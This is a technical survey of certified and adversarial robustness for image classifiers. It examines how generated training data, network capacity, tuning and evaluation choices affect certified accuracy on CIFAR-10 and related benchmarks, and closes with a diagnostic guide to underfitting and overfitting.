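Most of these experiments use generated data, because few datasets have unused images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set, and it can produce millions of them. It usually learns from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the classifier, so it has no outside information about what cats and trucks look like. This makes generated images a less clean test of the effect of more data than new photographs would be. They may help because they are easier to classify, or because a network can't memorise millions of them.

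### Four certified networks

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with 1, 5 or 10 million generated images. LOT and GloroNet (a version of LiResNet) limit how fast the output can change in the ℓ2 norm, and SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net do the same in the ℓ∞ norm. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, so the computation per epoch stayed the same, but 70% of the images were generated. The table compares each architecture's best certified test accuracy, in percent, with and without generated images.

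| Architecture | Norm and radius | Real images only | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | ℓ2 36/255 | 64.53 | 69.05 | 4.52 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.12 | 2.91 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 34.25 | 37.53 | 3.28 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.72 | 41.78 | 2.06 |

The largest gain with all other settings fixed was 5.28 points, for a SortNet trained for 6,000 epochs without dropout (a regulariser that switches off random neurons during training). But that network reached only 36.50% without the extra data, well below the best SortNet trained on real images. The gains in the table are smaller but fairer, and they still exceed the 0.5 to 1 point difference that Altstidl and colleagues say a different random seed or a small change in settings can make.

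The number of generated images hardly mattered beyond the first million. The length of training mattered much more, but only for networks that had generated images to learn from. These are certified accuracies for the largest LOT network:

| Epochs | Real images only | With 5 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.53 | 67.47 |
| 400 | 64.47 | 68.66 |
| 600 | 64.39 | 69.05 |

The accuracy of the network trained on real images stayed flat with three times as many epochs. It should have improved too if slow optimisation were the main limit.

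These networks did not show the late decline seen in adversarial training. Their certified accuracy differed by less than 0.5 points between the best and last epochs, and Altstidl and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is not a problem for the methods they tested. The generated images must therefore have helped in some way other than preventing a decline.

The results are evidence that underfitting is not the only problem with Lipschitz-bounded networks. But none of the four architectures uses IBP, so the results don't cover IBP-trained networks, for which the evidence of underfitting is strongest.

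### Does the generalisation gap predict the gain?

Altstidl and colleagues found that the wider a network's generalisation gap was without generated data, the more the network gained from adding it. With generated images, the gap almost disappeared. The fitted lines of gain against gap for the four architectures had similar slopes but different heights, so the gap predicts which version of an architecture will gain most, but not how much an untested architecture will gain.

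The pattern is clearest for SortNet. On real images alone, removing dropout widened the gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, removing dropout raised the best certified accuracy from 41.32% to 41.78%. This difference is small enough to be noise, but the version without dropout did better in all six combinations of training length and number of generated images, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Dropout helped when it was needed to limit overfitting, but it slightly lowered accuracy once the generated images were limiting overfitting instead.

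Two things weaken the correlation as evidence. Altstidl and colleagues measured the gap between training and test images in clean accuracy, which doesn't show how far certified accuracy falls. The gain also depends on the starting point. After 3,000 epochs, SortNet's best results with generated images were 41.32% with dropout and 41.71% without it, so the version without dropout gained more mostly because it had started lower.

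Generated data also helped different networks in different ways. LOT's clean accuracy rose by about 4 points, almost as much as its certified accuracy, while the radii it could certify stayed about the same. In the comparison with the largest gain, SortNet's clean accuracy barely changed, but it could certify larger radii on test images. Only LOT's improvement looks like better generalisation in the usual sense, since for SortNet it was the margin that generalised better. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) is a later version of this work.

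### Easier images or more images?

Hu, Leino and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images in each batch while training their enlarged LiResNet. These are certified test accuracies at ℓ2 36/255, in percent:

| Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

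Training on three generated images for every real one added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. A network trained only on generated images did 6.2 points better on CIFAR-10 than one trained only on real images.

This experiment did use a little outside information. Before training, the researchers discarded the 20% of generated images that a separate classifier, pretrained on 940 million other photographs, rated least convincing. But with equal numbers of real and generated images, this filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so it explains little of the gain.

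Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that generated images help a Lipschitz-bounded network by lowering the share of hard images in its training data. They prefer this to the more obvious explanation that the network lacked data. Their explanation fits their view that such networks underfit. They argue that the network uses much of its limited capacity to memorize hard images, such as outliers and images close to the boundary between two classes, which does nothing for robustness. Generated images are easier on average, since training accuracy rises faster on them, so mixing them in frees capacity for learning a robust boundary. In ordinary training, by contrast, they say a network can fit the hard images and learn something useful from them, so too many generated images can lower its accuracy.

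Hu, Leino and colleagues' own results don't fit this explanation very well. Training on generated images alone did worse than training on any mixture of real and generated images, when it should have worked best if easier images were all that mattered. They attribute this to overfitting, which would be strange in a network too small to fit its data. The result makes more sense if the network had enough capacity to learn quirks of the generated images that real images don't share.

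An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing difficulty and quantity independently. One network would train on 50,000 real images, another on a fixed set of 50,000 generated images, and a third on a million generated images, all for the same number of updates. If easier images free capacity, the second network should already do much better than the first. If quantity matters, most of the improvement should appear only in the third. A further run could use only generated images that are as hard as the real ones, measured by a reference network's loss.

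Measuring accuracy on the 50,000 real training images would also help distinguish between the explanations, because only the capacity explanation predicts low certified accuracy on these images when the network trains on them alone.

### Changing the number of real images

Prach and Lampert ran an experiment similar to one half of this one. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of the real CIFAR-10 training set, which changes the number of images but not their average difficulty. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation.

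Each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy at ℓ2 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Easier images can't explain this gain. Some of it may come from less repetition, since each image is repeated more often when the training set is smaller, but repetition is most harmful to networks that can overfit.

More computation with the same images also helped, but much less, and the improvement flattened as training got longer. A convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well after long training, which is surprising because convolutions help a great deal in ordinary image classification. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy followed the same S-shaped curve. It stayed near random guessing when images were very scarce, rose steadily with each doubling of the number of images, and flattened again as it approached 100%.

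Prach and Lampert offer a simple explanation for the steady rise. If a network's answer on a test image depends mainly on a few similar training images, the chance that the nth training image becomes one of them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n grows like the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the training set gives roughly the same improvement.

The same reasoning suggests that the goal could be far away. In CIFAR-10, as the training set grows, the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as if the images varied in about 28 independent directions. At that rate, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ training images to have one at an ℓ2 distance of about 1 from a test image. Neural networks can do better than copying their nearest neighbour, so this figure doesn't predict how many images they would need.

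Prach and Lampert also added up to a million generated images. Certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually faded when the network stayed the same size. The results of Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest a similar slowdown. A million extra images would make the CIFAR-10 training set 21 times as large, or 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that should add 22 points, but their best mixture added 8.9. Generated images seem to help less than new photographs, though the gains from photographs might have shrunk as well.

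The fading gains also show why the data test can't rule out a shortage of capacity. A network with enough capacity for 50,000 images can have too little for a million. In LipNeXt, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved consistently with network size only after they added generated images to the training data.

### Why robustness can need more data than accuracy

Prach and Lampert proved that a shortage of data can make robust classification impossible to learn even when ordinary classification is easy. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

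- Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean test accuracy on every problem in the family.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

In the family that the proof constructs, each example has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so they specify one corner of a cube. A hidden rule assigns one of the two classes to each corner. The last coordinate is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is very small.

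A classifier that needs only clean accuracy can read the class from the sign of the last coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to use the hidden rule. The rule is perfectly robust because small changes don't move an example from one corner to another. But the rule can assign classes to corners in any way, so the classes of some corners give no information about the others. On a corner missing from the training set, every learner is right half the time on average.

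The proof then makes the cube so large that most corners are missing from the training set. It sets d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. For n = 50,000, that gives 23 coordinates and 2²² corners, or about 4.2 million. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. A learner that gets all of these right and guesses on the rest has a robust accuracy of only about 50.6%.

The number of examples needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, d. Prach and Lampert also proved a partial converse. If the data lie in a unit cube and some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. With ten coordinates and δ = 0.1, that is 370 billion examples.

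*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) showed that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In its setting, as Prach and Lampert summarise it, the data in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a classifier that is robust at ℓ∞ radius ε needs a number of examples that grows at least like ε²√d / log d. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the newer theorem, but it arises in a more natural problem. Other work that Prach and Lampert cite shows that, for Gaussian data, extra examples can instead raise a robust linear classifier's test loss.

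These arguments apply regardless of how a network is trained or whether it can be certified. They imply that adversarial and certified training need more data for the same reason, so they can't explain why the two behave differently on their training images.

### Does CIFAR-10 resemble the theorem?

The theorem concerns artificial problems, which photographs may not resemble at all, so Prach and Lampert looked for the same ingredients in CIFAR-10 by training networks on selected principal components. Low-numbered components vary a lot from image to image, like the corners of the cube, while high-numbered ones vary very little, like the last coordinate. The accuracies are percentages, and certified accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

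| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The row that combines components 1–16 with 513–3,072 most closely resembles the theorem. An ordinary network classifies 86% of the test images correctly, almost entirely by using the small components. A robust network can't rely on those because an attacker could overwrite them. Using the 16 large components, it certifies 65% of its training images but only 35% of the test images.

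The resemblance is only partial. In the theorem, the large coordinates are useless on new examples, but in CIFAR-10 the first 16 components are enough to certify 31% of test images. Real images also have components 17 to 512, and adding these raises certified test accuracy to 61%, almost as high as with the complete images. CIFAR-10 therefore contains features that are both robust and useful on new images. But the small components help an ordinary network much more than a robust one, which explains why 50,000 images can be plenty for clean accuracy but too few for robustness.

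With components 513–3,072 alone, certified accuracy is as low on training images as on test images, so more images of that kind would be unlikely to help.

### Generated data in adversarial training

Adversarial training was the first to benefit from generated data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used generative models trained only on the original training set. The generated images closed much of the robustness gap between networks trained on that set alone and networks trained with additional real photographs. Even unrealistic images drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution could improve robustness. Some of the benefit can come from making memorisation harder, so a gain from generated data does not prove that a network lacked information about its classes.

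Extra data raises peak accuracy on attacked test images, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the decline that follows. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images still needed early stopping. That network trained on the same images many times. With enough generated images, a network can train on each one just once, so it doesn't repeatedly fit the same attacked image.

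Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks in this way to measure how robustness depends on scale. They used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights, between 5 and 100 million generated images, and generators of seven different qualities. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image once. All of them trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The test loss under attack closely followed the formula

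loss = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. Both B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the generated images, which the researchers measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This is a statistical distance between generated and real images, and a lower FID means better images.

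According to the fitted formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the generator is good. With ten times as much computation, each should be about three times as large. By this standard, the best earlier adversarially trained network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data. When Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million weights and more images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

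Their largest run used 500 million training samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

When the generator was poor, the network overfitted to the generator's peculiarities instead of memorising single images, which it never saw twice. Adding images stopped helping sooner when the images were worse. The simple formula didn't fit the results from the worst generator well, so Bartoldson and colleagues added a term for this effect.

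### The predicted plateau

Because of the floor in the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% as adversarial training scales up, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. In one version of the fit, the floor accounts for 0.48 of a predicted loss of 0.53 at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times the computation used for their best network. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which totalled a little over 10²² operations, and assumes that training methods and architectures don't improve.

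Newer work hasn't changed these conclusions much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the estimate of a plateau near 90% and the warning that low-quality images limit the benefit of scale. Brau and colleagues still cite Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They consider generated data effective for Lipschitz-bounded networks too, but doubt that it can be scaled indefinitely.

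Part of the error floor may come from the test itself. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made them ambiguous or turned them into convincing pictures of another class. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figures are rough, because only three people took part, all from the team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

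Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The network then learns to label a picture of a dog "cat", which is similar to Dong and colleagues' explanation of robust overfitting. More images won't correct such labels, because the attack can make new images invalid in the same way.

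## How can one tell which problem a given model has, and what should be done about it?

Most of the studies above certified only test images, so many of their results could reflect either underfitting or overfitting. Certifying some of a network's training images as well largely shows which problem it has, and usually takes no more than a day or two of computing.

### Measuring fit and gap

1. Choose one radius, one verifier and one time limit per image, and use them for both sets.
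2. Switch the network to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout and fixes the statistics that batch normalisation uses. Load the images without crops, flips or other augmentation.
3. Draw about 5,000 training images at random and take the whole test set. If someone tuned the training settings on the test set, use other images that had no part in the tuning.
4. Measure clean, attacked and certified accuracy on both sets.
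5. Subtract test from training accuracy for each of the three measures.

With these numbers of images and accuracies near 40%, the standard error of the certified gap is about 0.8 points. Kaulen and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP at ℓ∞ 2/255, their verifier took an average of 47 seconds per test image with a limit of 1,000 seconds, or about 130 hours for 10,000 images. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to about 21 hours and still identified most of the same best settings. At that rate, 5,000 training images take about 10 hours.

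Adversarially trained networks have almost no certified accuracy on either the training or the test set, so diagnosing them has to rely on accuracy under attack. The attack should be stronger than the one used in training, and it should be run on several checkpoints, because a single checkpoint can't show a decline late in training.

### Two worked cases

All the numbers in this example are illustrative, in percent.

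| Accuracy | Network A, training | Network A, test | Network B, training | Network B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55 | 51 | 92 | 78 |
| Attacked | 41 | 37 | 82 | 62 |
| Certified | 40 | 36 | 75 | 55 |

Network A has a certified test error of 64 points, made up of 60 points of training error and a 4-point gap between training and test error, so it underfits. Network B has an error of 45 points, of which 25 are training error and 20 are gap. It clearly overfits, but its training error is still the larger part, so poor generalisation is only part of its problem.

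The other rows help show where the training error comes from. Model A misclassifies 45% of its training images without any attack, an attack changes its answer on another 14%, and only 1% remain undecided. For model B, these figures are 8%, 10% and 7%.

The same numbers limit what each kind of change could add to certified test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | Most it could add to A | Most it could add to B |
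|---|---|---|
| Close the gap, with training certified accuracy unchanged | 4 | 20 |
| Certify every training image, with the gap unchanged | 60 | 25 |
| Use a perfect verifier | 1 | 7 |
| Certify every test image that the network already classifies correctly | 15 | 23 |

These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The first row shows the most that more data, early stopping and stronger regularisation can gain if they work only by narrowing the gap. The second row is much less realistic, because the gap usually widens as a network fits its training images more closely. Suppose a looser training loss raises A's training certified accuracy from 40% to 50% while its gap grows from 4 to 8 points. Test certified accuracy then rises from 36% to 42%. This 6-point gain is smaller than the 10 points A would gain if its gap stayed the same, but larger than the 4 points it could gain by closing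 its gap completely.

Actual gains from data are also smaller than the limit. The two SortNets that Altstidl and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs had gaps of 4.16 and 12.89 points, and generated images improved them by 1.60 and 4.27 points, or about 38% and 33% of the gap. Similar shares would give A about 1.4 points and B about 7. These estimates are rough because the shares come from one architecture and the gaps are in clean accuracy.

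### Changing one thing at a time

The limits don't identify the cause of a poor fit, so it helps to vary width, training length, regularisation, perturbation radius and data one at a time, and to measure performance on both the training and test sets after each change.

If a wider network certifies more training images and more test images, the original lacked capacity. If it certifies more training images only, the extra capacity is going into overfitting. If neither number changes, the bound or the optimiser is a more likely cause. Training on just 1,000 images helps check this, because a network that can't certify even those is unlikely to be failing because it has too few weights for the full dataset.

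If longer training raises both training and test accuracy, the model was underfitting. If training accuracy rises while test accuracy falls, the model has robust overfitting. For regularisation, the useful test is to reduce it. If removing dropout or a weight penalty improves both accuracies, it was too strong, but if training accuracy rises and test accuracy falls, it was limiting overfitting.

Training at a smaller radius can show whether the recipe works at all. If a network certifies most of its training images at 2/255 but few at 8/255, its basic set-up is sound and the difficulty comes from the larger radius.

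One can estimate whether more images would help, without collecting any, by training on a random half of the existing ones with the same number of updates. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, certified test accuracy fell by about 5 points with each halving. A similar fall suggests that more images would help, and almost no fall suggests that they would not.

Small differences in certified accuracy need repeated runs to confirm, since changing the random seed alone can shift it by as much as one percentage point. Mao and colleagues note in CTBENCH that the earlier results they compare with are the best of three seeds, which makes a single new run look worse than it is.

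Testing one change at a time can also miss gains from combining changes. When Altstidl and colleagues enlarged GloroNet from 6 blocks of 128 channels to 18 blocks of 256, certified accuracy rose by 1.07 points with real images alone and by 1.78 points with 5 million generated images. The width test is therefore worth repeating if more data has helped. Kaulen and colleagues compared a search over all of MTL-IBP's settings with one that varied only the weight of the interval loss. The full search found some better networks at 2/255, but the two searches did about equally well at 8/255.

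### Measurements that hide or invent a gap

The most serious mistake is to use a cheap bound on the training set and a complete verifier, which keeps splitting undecided cases until it has an answer or runs out of time, on the test set. Training code can log IBP-certified accuracy at almost no cost, so the comparison is tempting. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 test images with three verifiers at ℓ∞ 2/255, with these results in percent:

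| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

Mixing the verifiers would make a SABR network's test accuracy appear about 50 points higher than its training accuracy, which would at least look wrong. The error is easier to miss with plain IBP training, because IBP certifies only 1.77 points fewer images than the complete verifier. If the verifiers differed by the same amount on network A, its gap would appear to be about 2 points instead of 4.

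The choice between two complete verifiers matters far less. Mao and colleagues found that two of them gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. A verifier that uses little compute can also be good enough for choosing between settings. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the best networks of each method with both low-compute and complete verification. At 8/255, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 1, where 1 means the same order, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it was 0.33.

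Training logs also compute accuracy on augmented images, with dropout on, and average it over weights that change during the epoch, which tends to make the training figure too low and the gap too small. The training radius may also differ from the test radius. CTBENCH trained SABR at 3/255 for a test at 2/255, and on MNIST it trained every method at 0.2 for a test at 0.1, so certified accuracy in those logs would refer to a harder task than the test.

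Measuring training accuracy without augmentation corrects the figure but doesn't undo augmentation's effect on the weights. Prach and Lampert's experiment on principal components showed that low training accuracy can correctly reflect poor fit and still be weak evidence of limited capacity. Retraining once without augmentation or dropout is the way to test whether capacity is the limit.

The training and test sets need to be evaluated with the same fixed batch normalisation statistics. Researchers compute these statistics in different ways, some from clean images and others from clean and attacked images together. Mao and colleagues found published code that changed the statistics more than once before a single weight update, so different parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks.

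If the network trained on generated images, its fit should be measured on the original real images. Hu and colleagues found that generated images are easier on average, so accuracy on a mixture of the two would overstate the fit.

Counting inactive neurons to detect wasted capacity is a poor substitute for measuring fit. IBP training switches off many neurons, but Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off even more and still had higher clean and certified accuracy.

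### Images that no method certifies

Some of the training error may come from images that are hard for every available method. The six certified methods in CTBENCH fail on some of the same images both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and in other settings. These counts are out of 10,000 test images, and the expected counts assume that the methods fail independently.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected |
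|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

Any variation in difficulty between images makes networks share more failures than independence would predict, so exceeding that baseline shows little. The counts still show how much could be gained at most. On MNIST at 0.3, the best method, TAPS, fails to certify 605 images, and none of the six networks certifies 452 of those. Even choosing the best of the six networks for each image would add only 1.5 points. A better verifier would add less, because it could help only with the 71 images that are undecided. Of the other 534, TAPS misclassifies 144 without an attack, and attacks succeed on 390.

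A larger network doesn't remove most of these failures either. With IBP training on MNIST at 0.3, a five-layer network failed on 771 images and the seven-layer CNN7 failed on 620. Both networks failed on the same 526 images, compared with 48 expected by chance.

Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training could introduce images in order of difficulty. But the six methods share an architecture, a training set and a reliance on interval bounds, so an image that none of them certifies may still be certifiable. It would help to also count the training images that no method certifies. If there are about as many as in the test set, such images are hard to fit. If there are far fewer, the failures on test images are mostly failures to generalise.

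Some failures could be unavoidable. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) examines whether certified training falls short because of insufficient optimisation or a fundamental limit. The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier makes, because some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness can raise this minimum, because if the balls around two images of different classes overlap, no classifier can be right throughout both.

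Overlap is unlikely to explain many failures on CIFAR-10 training images at ℓ∞ 2/255. Two balls of that radius overlap only if the images differ by at most 4/255 in every value, which makes their ℓ2 distance at most 0.87. Prach and Lampert's results imply that almost all training images of different classes are more than 2 apart in ℓ2 distance. At 8/255, balls can overlap at distances of up to 3.5, so a distance above 2 doesn't rule out overlap.

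### How much depends on the settings?

A model can also fit poorly because nobody has found good training settings. Kaulen and colleagues tested this by retuning IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all with CNN7. For each method, dataset and radius, they ran three searches of 100 training runs each. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose what to try next. The settings they tuned included the optimiser, learning rate, ℓ1 penalty, ramp-up length, training radius and the balance between the parts of the loss.

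They scored each run by clean accuracy and by certified accuracy from verifiers that need little compute, then certified the most promising networks with a complete verifier. Each method's result is a Pareto front, a set of networks in which any network that is better than another on one measure is worse on the other. The table compares CTBENCH's networks ("before") with networks from these fronts ("after"), in percent.

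| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Clean, before | Clean, after | Certified, before | Certified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 69.18 | 55.99 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 76.33 | 57.11 | 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 80.15 | 63.61 | 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 79.87 | 64.41 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 50.98 | 35.28 | 35.35 |
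| CIFAR-10 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 52.47 | 32.59 | 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 56.06 | 35.34 | 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 54.18 | 35.41 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 32.12 | 19.82 | 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 30.82 | 22.14 | 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 | 42.10 | 20.96 | 27.42 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 39.75 | 27.73 | 30.67 |

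SABR's results on TinyImageNet show that it is easy to blame capacity too early. Clean accuracy rose by more than 11 points and certified accuracy by more than 6 with essentially the same architecture. One of the main differences was the size of SABR's small box, which shrank from 0.4 to 0.001 of the training radius. IBP also improved when its loss gave more weight to clean images than in earlier work. So at the smaller radii, poor tuning caused some of what looked like a limit of certified training.

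At 8/255, the search often improved clean accuracy but barely changed certified accuracy. The best MTL-IBP network reached 35.74% and the best IBP network 35.35%, a difference smaller than the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues treat as meaningful. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP-based methods. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because each method had 300 runs. A different architecture or more data might still help, since neither was varied at this radius. The number of epochs was also fixed, and Kaulen and colleagues used larger batches than usual for speed, although their preliminary experiments suggested that this lowers accuracy.

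The ℓ1 penalties that the search chose are indirect evidence about fit. At 8/255, all the settings listed in the paper use a penalty below 0.7 millionths, while those for SABR and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet use between 6 and 12 millionths. The search didn't start from earlier settings, so it independently supports CTBENCH's finding that a penalty against overfitting helps little at 8/255.

Kaulen and colleagues chose all these networks by their test accuracy. To see how much this matters, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random 20% of the training images held out for tuning, then certified the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, for every network tuned on held-out images, some network tuned on the test set was at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. They report the same for 8/255 in the main text but allow for exceptions in the appendix.

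They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. Published test accuracies are therefore higher than the accuracy to expect on new images, and gaps computed from them are too small. If tuning on the test set added 1 point to network A's test accuracy, its real gap would be 5 points instead of 4.

This is not direct evidence that the weights overfit the training images, because choosing the best of many networks by test accuracy inflates the result even for a method that doesn't overfit during training. Holding out a fifth of the images also leaves 40,000 for training, and the paper doesn't say whether the final networks trained on all 50,000. If they didn't, the missing images alone would lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points at Prach and Lampert's rate of 5 points per doubling, although that rate comes from Lipschitz-bounded networks.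 The paper plots the difference without giving its size, so the two effects are hard to separate. Retraining networks with the chosen settings on all 50,000 images and using the test set only once would be a cleaner test.

Poor tuning makes a method's published results look worse than they should, while tuning on the test set makes them look better. Kaulen and colleagues found that poor settings had made older methods in particular look worse than they are. Showing that a new loss fixes underfitting therefore requires comparing it with an older method tuned with equal effort, and claims about generalisation need to be tested on images not used for tuning.

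### Matching results to remedies

A network can match several rows of this table, as network B does, and the remedies are then worth testing separately before combining them.

| Pattern of results | Supports | Speaks against |
|---|---|---|
| Low certified accuracy on training images, small gap | Looser or smoother training loss | More data |
| Wider network certifies more training and test images | More width | Stronger regularisation |
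| New optimiser or slower ramp-up certifies more of both | Better optimisation | Larger network |
| Weaker penalty or less dropout improves both sets | Less regularisation | More data |
| High certified accuracy on training images, wide gap | More data, real or generated | More width alone |
| Half the training images, much lower test accuracy | More data | Longer training alone |
| Attacked test accuracy falls late, attacked training accuracy rises | Early stopping, weight perturbation | Longer training |
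| PGD suddenly defeats a single-step-trained network on training images | Multi-step attack, interval term | More data |
| Attacked accuracy far above certified accuracy on both sets | Stronger verifier, more weight on the bound | More data |
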